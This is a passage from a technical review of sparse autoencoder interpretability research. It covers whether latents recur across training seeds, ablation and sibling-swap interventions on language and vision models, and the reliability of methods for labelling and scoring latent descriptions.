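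Two papers prove that features can be recovered under favourable conditions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE can recover all the features and nothing else when features are so rare that two are almost never present at once. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) shows that one can identify the smallest set of features that accounts for the data, even without knowing their number in advance, if each input contains few features and their directions are nearly perpendicular.

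Dictionaries can agree even when they are trained on different networks. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, consider two networks that store the same sparse features in different arrangements of neurons. If the arrangements meet a condition related to the spark and the method finds the exact sparse descriptions, the recovered features match perfectly except for order and sign. In an experiment with 64 known features and networks of 32 neurons, the SAE latents of two networks matched much better than their neurons did, but not perfectly.

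Peng and colleagues prove a broader uniqueness result that covers dictionaries of different sizes. If the network has $M$ atoms and uses at most $K$ at once, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ latents must use at least $2K$ of them for some activations to describe them all exactly. The result does not rule out other exact descriptions with more than $M$ latents and the same limit $K$, so it gives limited reassurance about very wide dictionaries. It also assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly for all activations, but the evidence supports only the weaker version.

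### Noise or a free choice of axes

A latent can fail to reappear in another dictionary because it is an artifact of one training run, or because it describes real structure that has no preferred set of axes.

Suppose activations vary within a plane and form a round cloud, with the same normal distribution in every direction. Horizontal and vertical axes describe the cloud well, but axes rotated by 30 degrees describe it equally well, however much data we collect, because rotation leaves the distribution unchanged. Squires and Ravikumar discuss this symmetry as the reason a classical method for separating independent sources fails on normally distributed data. If the points instead lay along two lines, those lines would be the best axes, because each point would need only one active latent.

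For the round cloud, different seeds would find the same plane but might divide it differently. When individual latents do not reappear across seeds, checking whether the whole region does can therefore distinguish a free choice of axes from noise.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of different SAEs lie largely in the same subspace. They measured how well the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents captured those of another, and the fit was close to the fit within a single SAE. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents from their decoder directions also worked almost as well on another SAE. These results would be surprising if the unstable latents were pure noise.

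The region is large, however. The effective dimension of the unstable latents, which measures how many directions they spread across, is 59 to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable latents. With 768-entry activation vectors, this is roughly 450 to 500 dimensions for the unstable latents. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of the squared length of an average vector, so the similar fit within and across SAEs is more informative than the overlap alone.

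The researchers also built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in almost every run, while the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of about 25%. This shows that crowding features into a few dimensions is enough to produce unstable latents. But the 20 features were real, and the researchers partly recovered them with a different analysis. Failure to reappear therefore does not prove that a region has no correct axes, since an SAE may be unable to find them. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability in real models.

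The usual threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, can also hide an arbitrary choice of axes, because it lets latents match at angles of up to about 46 degrees. Suppose one SAE has four latents in a plane, pointing up, down, left and right, and another SAE has the same four rotated by 45 degrees. Every latent is within 45 degrees of one in the other SAE, so the test counts all four as reappearing, although no rotation could make the two sets more different. In three or more dimensions the test can detect some rotations, but two latents that match at 0.7 can still have considerably different boundaries.

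Lim and colleagues found that latents with many close neighbours in the same dictionary reappeared more often than isolated ones. They had expected the opposite, because a crowded region should leave more freedom to rotate. Crowding also predicted stability better than any of the five other measures they tried. Matched latents fired on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best matches showed almost no correlation, so the matches were not just the result of having many similar directions to choose from.

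So not all crowded regions allow a free choice of axes. Lim and colleagues suggest that these regions may contain important concepts that every training run has to represent. Another possibility is that they contain families of narrow latents that split from a common concept. If the activations contain small but regular differences, training favors splitting the concept along them, whatever the seed. The name-order latents in GPT-2 small, described earlier, may be an example.

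## Testing fine distinctions by intervention

Comparing dictionaries leaves out the network's later layers, so it cannot show whether those layers respond to a difference that appears in every training run. An intervention tests this by changing the activation vector, running the later layers on the changed version and comparing the outputs. Some changes test a fine distinction much more directly than others.

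### What ablation, steering and interchange show

Ablating a latent tests whether its contribution is necessary. If the output changes, later layers were using something in that contribution on those inputs. But the effect can look more specific than it is, as with the earlier latents for investment banks and river banks. If both write the same direction, the effect of ablating each one matches its label only because the two latents fire in different kinds of text.

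Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activation, often on inputs where the latent is off. It tests whether the direction is sufficient to change the output in a certain way. It does not show that the network uses the direction this way on ordinary text, since the researcher chooses where to add it and how strongly. Steering would reveal that the two "bank" latents are equivalent only if the researcher tried both in the same text.

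An interchange intervention can support a more exact claim than ablation. RAVEL (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models), a benchmark by Huang and colleagues (2024) that Hoang and colleagues use, applies the method to facts about cities. The model first completes the sentence "The city of Paris is located in the country of". The researcher then copies part of the model's internal state from the same sentence about Tokyo into the run on Paris. The intervention succeeds if the model now answers "Japan" but still gives Paris's language and continent. Success shows that the copied part carries the country separately from the other attributes, whereas ablation could show only that the model needs this part to answer "France".

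That claim applies to the copied part as a whole. Hoang and colleagues ran a version of RAVEL that searches for the smallest set of latents that supports the interchange. In three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 latents, the search selected 12,900 latents (ReLU), 2,828 (TopK) and 3,654 (Matryoshka). An interchange with thousands of latents can show that together they carry a city's country, but not that the network treats any two of them differently.

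### Swapping one sibling for another

The most direct test of a fine distinction is to swap two siblings, A and B, which are narrow latents that divide up one broader concept. The researcher replaces A's direction with B's at the same strength, then does the reverse. This is the same swap that defines role-equivalence.

The size of the change needs a scale, and the effect of ablating A provides one:

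$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert F(x - f_A(x)\,d_A + f_A(x)\,d_B) - F(x) \rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert F(x - f_A(x)\,d_A) - F(x) \rVert^2}.$$

In the earlier base64 example, each of three latents wrote a shared direction of length 1 plus its own offset of length 0.3. Swapping two of them keeps the shared direction and moves the offset by $0.3\sqrt{3} \approx 0.52$. If later layers depend only on the shared direction, the score is 0. If they respond equally to every direction, it is $0.27/1.09 \approx 0.25$. If they depend only on the offsets, it is $0.27/0.09 = 3$, because a wrong offset is further from the right one than no offset is. Ablation would change the output in all three cases, so it would not show whether the network uses the fine distinction.

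In this example, the swap also has the advantage of producing a vector that often occurs in the network, because another kind of base64 string would have produced exactly the same one. Ablation leaves a vector with neither the shared direction nor an offset, and such a vector may never occur in base64 text. The swapped vector can still be unusual in context, because the surrounding tokens come from the original string.

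The inputs should include texts for which the two labels imply different continuations, such as a sentence whose continuation depends on whether a bank lends money. Swapping in an unrelated latent at the same strength also helps. If even that has no effect, the test was not sensitive enough to show that the siblings are equivalent.

Two experiments come close to this test, but neither swapped siblings from one dictionary. Makelov and colleagues swapped two averaged name-order vectors in GPT-2 small, but not the ten latents that divided name order among them. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports that Cao and colleagues (2026) matched features across the layers of a language model and checked each match by replacing one feature with the other. The other evidence discussed here is less direct, because it comes mainly from removing or adding latents without substituting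 a sibling.

### Ablating matched latents in two dictionaries

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li asks whether counterpart latents from two training runs have the same effect. The experiments use DINOv2 and SigLIP, which each turn an image into a grid of vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds and sampled 128 latents from each. Pairing every sampled latent with its closest counterpart in each of the other four SAEs gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

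For each pair, let $\delta_A$ be the change in the encoder's output when Li ablates the first latent, and $\delta_B$ the change from separately ablating its match. The output error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta_B - \delta_A \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta_A \rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over a fixed set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. The match can fail by missing part of the first effect or by adding an effect of its own.

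| Setting | Active latents per token | Pairs that pass | Latents that pass with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 304 (12%) | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,057 (41%) | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 76 | 1,790 (70%) | 368 of 640 |

Ablating a latent is not enough by itself to produce a pass. In each setting, Li also matched the latents with those of SAEs whose decoder directions stayed random, and none of the 3,200 pairs passed. These control SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately and had two to five times as many active latents, so they differ from the trained ones in more than their directions. A second control avoids this problem by shuffling the matches among the sampled latents of the trained SAEs, and none of its 4,608 pairs passed either.

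The choice of bound changes how many pairs pass but not the ranking of the settings. For DINOv2's layer 6, 7.5% of pairs pass with a bound of 0.1 and 16.3% with a bound of 0.5. These shares may be low partly because the SAEs there are dense. With 552 active latents, the uniqueness condition requires a spark above 1,104, but DINOv2's activation vectors have 768 entries, so a dictionary's spark cannot exceed 769. SAEs trained from two different seeds are therefore not guaranteed to find the same dictionary. But the settings also differ in the layer used and the number of layers after it, so the experiment cannot show that density is the cause.

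Two latents are usually counted as shared if their cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. No pair below that standard passed the ablation test in any of the three settings, but between 11% and 41% of the pairs above it also failed, depending on the setting. Counting matches this way will therefore include some pairs whose latents have noticeably different effects when ablated.

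Later layers can magnify a difference that looks small at the edited layer, but this seems to have been rare in these two encoders. Li found eight pairs whose result at the edited layer consistently disagreed with their result at the output, and retested them on new images. The disagreement persisted for one pair. Its two latents contributed nearly the same vectors at the edited layer, with an error of 0.178, but the output error was 0.451.

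### Why a failed match can still be the same concept

Li's measure of the error at the edited layer makes it easier to see what a failure means. It compares the contributions of the two latents before any later layer acts on them:

$$E = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, and $\rho$ is the cosine between the two latents' activation vectors over all tokens. The ratio $r$ is the norm of the second activation vector divided by the norm of the first. The error is zero only if the latents have the same decoder direction, fire on the same tokens and fire equally strongly.

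Suppose that one SAE has a single latent for dogs. The other has two, which write exactly the same direction and each fire on half of the dog tokens at the same strength as the single latent. If one of these halves is the match, then $c = 1$ and both $r$ and $\rho$ equal $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. The error is

$$E = 1 + 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5,$$

which is twice the bound. If the halves fire on separate images with equally large effects, the output error is also 0.5, because the match reproduces the effect exactly on one half and misses it on the other. The pair fails even though the two halves are perfectly role-equivalent and the network may have only one concept of a dog.

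If the match covers a share $q$ of the original latent's squared activation, the error is $1 - q$, so the match has to cover at least three quarters to pass. If the original is instead one part of the dog latent and the match is the whole, the error is $1/q - 1$, where $q$ is the part's share of the whole's squared activation. For an even split, that error is 1.0. A match can therefore fail because the latents divide the same tokens differently.

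Li allowed for this by trying replacements made of several latents. One method added latents from the second SAE one at a time, up to eight, choosing whichever most reduced the error at the edited layer. In the dog example, this method would add the second half and bring the error to zero. The other method fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE.

| Setting | Single match | Up to eight latents | Weighted sum of all latents |
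|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 | 304 | 345 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 | 1,058 | 1,104 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 1,790 | 1,795 | 1,852 |

The totals barely rose. In any setting, the weighted sum met the 0.7 standard for at most 11 of the pairs that had fallen below it. DINOv2's layer 6 had 2,048 such pairs. Clean splits therefore cannot explain most of the failures. The two dictionaries seem more often to divide the activations differently, so no small group of latents in one adds up to a latent in the other.

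This conclusion applies to dictionaries of equal width. Splitting should be more common between a narrow dictionary and a wide one, so a test that allows several replacements could give a very different result there from a test of single matches. Li's experiment also cannot show which of two dictionaries divides concepts better. A failure shows only that the ablations differ, and a distinction that both SAEs draw could pass even if the network ignores it.

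### When one latent has many effects

The effect of ablating a latent can also vary from one text to another, which makes its role harder to identify. Hoang and colleagues studied this variation in Gemma-2-2B. For a given latent, they took up to 64 contexts in which it fires and ran the later layers twice on each, once with the SAE's full reconstruction and once with the latent removed from it. They then subtracted the first run's logits, the model's scores for every possible next token, from the second's, which gave a cloud of points, one per context. Because both runs start from the reconstruction, the SAE's own error isn't counted as an effect of the latent.

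To find out whether the effects share a direction, they scaled each of the $n$ changes to a vector $v_i$ of length one and averaged the cosine over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k.$$

A value near one means that removing the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time. If the value was low, the next step was to look for other patterns, such as effects that point in opposite directions along one line, fall into a few clusters, or stay within a few dimensions.

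The researchers compared two kinds of latent. Value-like latents carry fairly fixed information, and for these they used latents already selected with RAVEL for a city's country. Pointer-like latents support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. In one task, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and copy the next word. Another task used rules about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a stopin". For each task, the researchers selected latents that fired on at least 90% of the prompts.

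Effects with one shared direction were rare in both groups. Among value-like latents with at least eight usable contexts, only 5 of 7,715 had such effects in the ReLU SAE, 14 of 1,167 in the TopK SAE and 6 of 1,750 in the Matryoshka SAE. Only three of the 239 pointer-like cases had them. The groups differed more in how often effects had a looser, low-dimensional pattern. About 14% to 36% of the value-like latents had such a pattern, depending on the SAE, compared with three of the pointer-like cases. Of the remaining pointer-like cases, 74 were diffuse and 159 met none of the criteria.

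The pointer-like latents still matter to the tasks. In the TopK SAE, ablating nine of them together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that matches trigger words to labels. Ablating nine other latents with similar firing rates and strengths left accuracy at about 94%. A latent can therefore do the same job across prompts while its effect on the logits varies. For example, if a latent helps the model copy a word, removing it should lower the score for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The label "promotes *apple*" would be much too narrow for this latent, even if it accurately described the effect in the first prompt.

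For the same reason, a sibling swap should compare outputs one context at a time. If two latents each push the output one way in half their contexts and equally far the other way in the rest, both have an average effect of zero, even if they have opposite effects in every context. Variation in one latent's effects is also poor evidence that it combines several concepts. Hoang and colleagues note that separate clusters of effects might come from different prompt templates or token positions.

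The researchers used different tasks and selection methods to choose the two groups, which may explain some of the contrast between them. In the copying task, the correct word also changes from prompt to prompt by design. A single shared direction is rare in both groups and all three SAEs, so the selection is less likely to explain that result. All of the evidence comes from one layer of one model.

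### Latents for single words

A latent that fires on one word and its variants has about as specific a label as a latent can have, and its predicted effect is easy to check. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated such latents in every available layer of seven combinations of language model and SAE, and measured the change in the logit of the corresponding token. In 178 of 208 layers, the logit fell significantly more than when they ablated randomly chosen latents with similar activation.

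These latents therefore carry information about their word that the model uses, but the average effect of ablating them is often small. For latents that stand for ordinary nouns, ablation lowered the word's logit by an average of 0.063, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. Only 13% of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. The effects were larger for numbers, where the average drop was 0.522 and 58% of latents changed the logit by more than 0.1.

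The test measures only one word's logit, so it cannot show that the latent affects that word specifically. If ablating a latent for "refrigerator" lowered the logits for "fridge" and "freezer" by the same amount, the test would still count it as a success. Showing that the network uses the narrower concept would also require measuring the logits of related words or swapping in one of their latents.

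In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) examine those neighbours without running the model on any text. They multiply a latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activation into logits, which estimates how much the latent promotes each token. One latent in Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice", "chilled" and "coldest" among its ten most promoted tokens. Judged by the tokens it promotes, the latent's concept seems closer to cold and cooling in general than to any one of those words.

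They tested such predictions by ablating latents that promote a coherent group of tokens. They compared each one with a second latent that fired at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length, but promoted no coherent group. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the first latent had the larger effect on its top token in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits for the first latent, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the second.

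These effects are far larger than the averages Cho and colleagues report, probably because Liu and Deng measured each latent on the prompt that activated it most strongly, while Cho and colleagues averaged over all the positions where a latent was active. A latent's role can thus be much clearer on its strongest example than in ordinary use.

Some roles have no clear connection to a word. Liu and Deng also multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices, which determine where each attention head attends. They found some latents that strongly affect what a position attends to and others that affect how much attention a position receives. Ablating these latents changed the relevant attention much more than ablating comparison latents did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161 for the first kind and between 9 and 37 for the second.

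The same calculation could serve as a quick screen for sibling latents. If a head's matrices turn both decoder directions into nearly the same query and the same key, the difference between them is unlikely to affect which tokens that head attends to. If the results differ, a swap on actual text could show whether the difference reaches the output. The screen cannot replace the swap, because Liu and Deng's projections cover only the next attention layer and the final logits, and other components could still separate the two latents.

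### Latents that never fire for their feature

An ablation can also have no effect because the latent was already off. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes the test mentioned earlier, in which the latents matched to a small artificial network's 22 known features did not always fire. The network stores these features in eight dimensions. In the degraded dictionary, only one of the 17 silent matches had a cosine of 0.90 or more with its feature, so most were poor matches anyway. In the well-trained dictionary, both silent matches had a cosine above 0.999.

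A rerun showed the cause in the well-trained dictionary. The network stored some features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the SAE learned one latent for each pair. A latent that cannot take negative values fires for only one of the two features. For example, one latent fired whenever feature 1 was present, and ablating it moved that feature's output 535 times as much as the average output for the others. It never fired for feature 8, so ablating it had no effect on that feature, but subtracting the latent's direction raised feature 8's output 310 times as much as the others.

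This direction is related to feature 8, but the latent does not detect that feature. If we used only ablation, we would miss the relationship, and if we used only steering, we would wrongly conclude that the latent detects feature 8. The case also shows that a dictionary can be too coarse, since it has one latent where the network has two features.

An accompanying test on GPT-2 small gives only weak evidence about real models. It compared 83 hand-written concepts with the latents at one layer, using a looser cosine threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a match, and one of the matching latents never fired when its concept was present. The median ablation moved the target concept's words just 1.63 times as much as other concepts' words. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The latent may be very general, or the method of estimating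 concept directions may have given unrelated concepts similar directions.

### Redundancy and unusual activations

If ablating an active latent changes nothing, other parts of the activation may carry the same information. Suppose a later component adds the contributions of two latents but caps the total at 1, and each latent contributes 1. Removing either latent leaves the response at 1, while removing both reduces it to 0. Each latent looks unnecessary when tested alone, even though the component depends on the information they share.

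Cho and colleagues measured something like this by checking how far a word fell in the model's ranking of tokens after they removed its latent. They estimated the ranking directly from the activation at the same layer. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word stayed within twice its original rank for 96% to 98% of latents. For most of the Gemma SAEs they tested, the figure was between 62% and 71%. The rest of the activation is therefore often enough to identify the word.

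Cho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how the SAEs were made. That is hard to establish, because the LlamaScope SAEs are for Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, while the others in this comparison are for Gemma models. One Gemma SAE family also reached 91% on the smallest model. They acknowledge that training data, dictionary width and other details vary together.

Redundancy can hide a difference between siblings in the same way. If another latent also signals that a text is about rivers, replacing the river-bank latent with the investment-bank latent may leave the output unchanged even though the network distinguishes the two kinds of bank. Swapping the whole group of latents that separate river texts from financial ones would test whether redundancy is hiding the difference.

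An intervention can also fail because it pushes the activation outside the range that later layers handle normally. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a check in which the matching latent pointed away from its feature, so the first version of the code steered in the wrong direction. The network's output stage sets negative values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly zero. With the correct sign, the effect was positive. Similarly, a large edit to a language model can push a component to a level where further changes have no effect.

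Unusual activations can produce false positives too, since a vector that never occurs in ordinary use may disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the concept. Using strengths taken from real inputs reduces both risks, which is one reason to swap siblings at the strength that A already had. Redundancy seems the more serious problem when ablating a single latent, because this usually changes the activation only slightly. Unusual activations are a greater concern when steering uses large values or an experiment removes many latents at once.

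### A null result with a positive control

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) deals with several of these problems in a study of PolarBERT, a transformer trained on signals from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event as a vector of 256 numbers, and a final component, the direction head, uses only this vector to predict where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained SAEs on these vectors and found latents for physical properties such as brightness and the quality of the detector's signals.

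The researchers removed or overwrote these latents, both one at a time and in families, but the predicted direction barely changed. Redundancy within a family therefore cannot explain the result, though latents outside it could still carry the same information. The vector is the direction head's only input, so the information could not have reached it by another route. Poor reconstruction does not explain the result either, because replacing the vector with the SAE's reconstruction moved the prediction by 0.65 degrees on average, compared with 56 degrees for the average vector.

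The researchers then trained a second component on the same vectors to predict the size of the model's error. Intervening on latents for brightness and signal quality did change this component's output. The latents therefore carry usable information that interventions can reveal, but the direction head makes little use of it. Because individual latents are specific to one training run, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues draw conclusions about the model only from patterns and causal results that recur across runs.

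The two components are a real case of the earlier two-reader example. A monitor later trained on the activations is also a new reader, and it may depend on a difference between siblings that the original model does not use.

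## How precisely a feature's description can be tested

In a separate step after training, a language model reads some of the texts that activate a latent and writes a label for it, such as "Albert Einstein" or "river banks". The label can therefore be narrower or broader than the latent, and the usual tests of labels often miss the difference.

### How latents get their names

Bills and colleagues introduced the basic method for writing and scoring descriptions of individual neurons in 2023, and *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how researchers apply it to SAEs. Researchers record where a latent fires in a large body of text and pick a small sample of documents from across its range of activations. A language model reads the sample and writes a description, usually of 10 to 20 tokens. To score the description, a model uses it to guess how strongly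 the latent fires on various texts, and the researchers calculate the correlation between these guesses and the real activations.

In a simpler test, a model uses the description to predict only whether the latent fires on a text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 wrote each description from the 40 texts that activated the latent most strongly. A model then used the description to judge 100 texts. The latent fired on 50 of them, at strengths from across its whole range, and did not fire on the other 50. Writing descriptions for 540 latents cost about $5 and scoring them cost about $45, which gives researchers a reason to keep the tests small.

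The choice of texts affects how narrow a label is. Suppose a latent fires on all contract clauses, but most strongly on those about compensation for losses. A model given only the texts that activate the latent most strongly may label it "compensation clauses", and this label would get a perfect score on a test that uses only the same kind of text. Testing the label on texts that activate the latent weakly would show that it is too narrow.

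### Why a good score may not separate neighbouring concepts

Labels that are too broad are harder to detect. Suppose the latent fires on every token in contract clauses and nowhere else, and that contract clauses make up 0.01% of all tokens and other legal text makes up 0.1%. On random text, predictions based on the label "contract clauses" are always right, and those based on "legal text" are right 99.9% of the time, even though more than 90% of legal text never activates the latent. Predicting that the latent never fires would be more accurate than using "legal text", at 99.99%.

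Using equal numbers of active and inactive texts solves the last problem but does not help distinguish the two labels. Both labels fit all 50 active texts. If one text in a thousand is legal but not part of a contract, a random sample of 50 inactive texts has a 5% chance of including one. The expected accuracy is 100% for "contract clauses" and 99.95% for "legal text".

This gap is much smaller than the noise in such scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran a set of standard tests five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The average description score was 0.839, and two single runs had to differ by at least 0.016 for the difference to be reliable. This threshold is 32 times the gap between the two legal labels. It applies to an average over many latents, so the score of a single latent is presumably noisier.

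### An early audit of neuron descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined descriptions that Bills and colleagues had produced with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The original scores used ten texts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". If a share $p$ of all texts mention 2001, the random texts expose the mistake with probability

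$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p,$$

or about 0.5% when $p$ is one in a thousand.

The researchers therefore chose texts that could expose such mistakes. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the description.

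On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the strings that fitted its description, and only 50% of the strings that activated it fitted the description. One neuron, described as responding to the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". Among the 300 neurons, descriptions with higher original scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1), but all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would make a correlation hard to detect.

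Vague wording adds to the problem. The description "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" does not make clear whether the neuron should fire on "1995". More than 30% of the descriptions in the original project contained the phrase "related to", which can exclude very little even when the description sounds specific.

These were neurons rather than SAE latents, and researchers now use stronger models to write descriptions, so the error rates may differ today. The argument about rare counterexamples still applies to any test that uses a small random sample.

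### Near misses

A near miss is a text about a neighbouring concept, such as a court judgment when the label is "contract clauses". Near misses let researchers count two kinds of error separately. False positives, which fit the label but do not activate the latent, suggest that the label is too broad. Missed cases, which activate the latent but do not fit the label, suggest that it is too narrow.

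Suppose we test three labels for the contract latent on 50 active texts, 50 random inactive texts and 50 pieces of other legal writing. One contract clause in ten concerns compensation. The expected errors are:

| Label | Missed cases, active texts | False positives, random texts | False positives, other legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | 0 | 0.05 | 50 |
| Contract clauses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
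| Compensation clauses | 45 | 0 | 0 |

Over all 150 texts, the description "legal text" is right 67% of the time and "compensation clauses" 70%. These scores are close, so accuracy alone doesn't show that "legal text" is too broad and "compensation clauses" too narrow.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes near misses in its test of latents' descriptions. For each latent, the researchers collect up to 50 texts on which it is inactive but another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. One language model writes the descriptions, and another tests them on a separate set of articles. The near misses should often be texts that activate a latent's siblings, and a narrow description most needs testing on those texts.

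The researchers select these texts because the latent does not fire on them, so testing on them can reveal false positives but not missed cases. To find out whether the contract latent also fires on court judgments, they would have to choose judgments by content, regardless of whether the latent fires.

A poor result on near misses can also mean that the latent has no clear concept to describe. For example, the ten name-order latents in GPT-2 small each fired on a different set of sentences, and none of the sets had an evident meaning. If a dictionary split contract clauses between two latents this way, "contract clauses" might be the best label for both, and every text that activated one latent would be a false positive for the other.

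### Writing new texts to test a label

Another approach is to write new texts that fit a label and see whether the latent fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, described as responding to instructions for web development. Texts based on this description did not activate the latent, but texts based on a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language, activated it strongly. Neuronpedia described another latent as responding to third-person singular verbs, but it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The narrower label was better in both cases, though the developers of a competing method chose these examples to illustrate its strengths.

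*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes a version of this test that needs no description. A language model reads 15 texts that activate a latent and writes ten similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In preliminary experiments, the new texts were less likely to activate the latent when the model was also given its description. The descriptions seem to have left out or distorted something that the examples conveyed.

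Some latents that looked interpretable had low sensitivity. Such a latent may fire only under a condition that isn't obvious from the label or the examples. It may miss some cases because of absorption, like the latent for words starting with S that did not fire on "short". Or the new texts may not have matched the concept. Individual scores are also imprecise because each latent was tested on only ten texts. A latent that fires on half of all suitable texts could easily score anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

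### Words with several senses

One can also use words with several meanings to test whether latents separate neighbouring concepts. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same sense in both sentences in half of the pairs and different senses in the other half, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent was most active on the word in both sentences.

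They report several scores for publicly available SAEs. Converted into the share of pairs with the same strongest latent, the results are:

| Model | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 94% | 62% |
| Pythia-70m | 72% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74% | 70% |

In GPT-2 small, the strongest latent carries some information about a word's sense, but more often than not it stays the same when the sense changes. In the other two models, it carries almost none. Someone who labelled the strongest latent for "space" after reading only sentences about astronauts could easily make the label too narrow.

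Both columns are necessary because an SAE whose latents fired at random would seem to distinguish word senses almost perfectly. Its strongest latent would almost never be the same in two sentences, even when the word meant the same thing in both. The Gemma SAE's strongest latent differed in 26% of the same-sense pairs. Those latents may draw distinctions finer than word senses, or they may respond to something else in the sentence.

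The test has two important limits. It uses only the strongest latent, so it would miss a latent for the right sense that was second strongest. Its senses also come from an existing data set, in which an open space in a jungle and a space between teeth have the same sense. A dictionary with separate latents for clearings and gaps would score lower, even if the network treated them differently.

In SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained on GPT-2's fourth layer, accuracy rose as the dictionary widened, from 60% with 6,144 latents to 67% with 49,152, then fell to 66% with 98,304. Guessing would give 50%. At the sixth layer, accuracy was still rising slightly at the largest width.

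### Dictionaries with random parts

A good description score would be stronger evidence for a label if dictionaries that had learned little scored badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by training SAEs with some parts held at or near random values. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. A third had fixed random encoder directions, so adjusting a latent's threshold was the only way training could change when it fired.

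The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that identifies a concept from a single latent. "Editing" is the score on RAVEL, the interchange benchmark introduced earlier.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
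| Decoder fixed | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder was near random. Latents in the restricted SAEs had labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities".

Across two models, several layers and two SAE designs, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than restricted ones in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The results also depend on which part of the SAE was restricted. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that restricted SAEs match trained ones on standard tests is therefore somewhat too strong.

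Training can also still change the SAE's near-random decoder substantially. Each decoder direction has length one and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This allows a perpendicular component of length up to 0.6, which training can point anywhere, so a latent's direction could reach a cosine of about 0.6 with a real feature. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which limits this component to 0.31, the editing score fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

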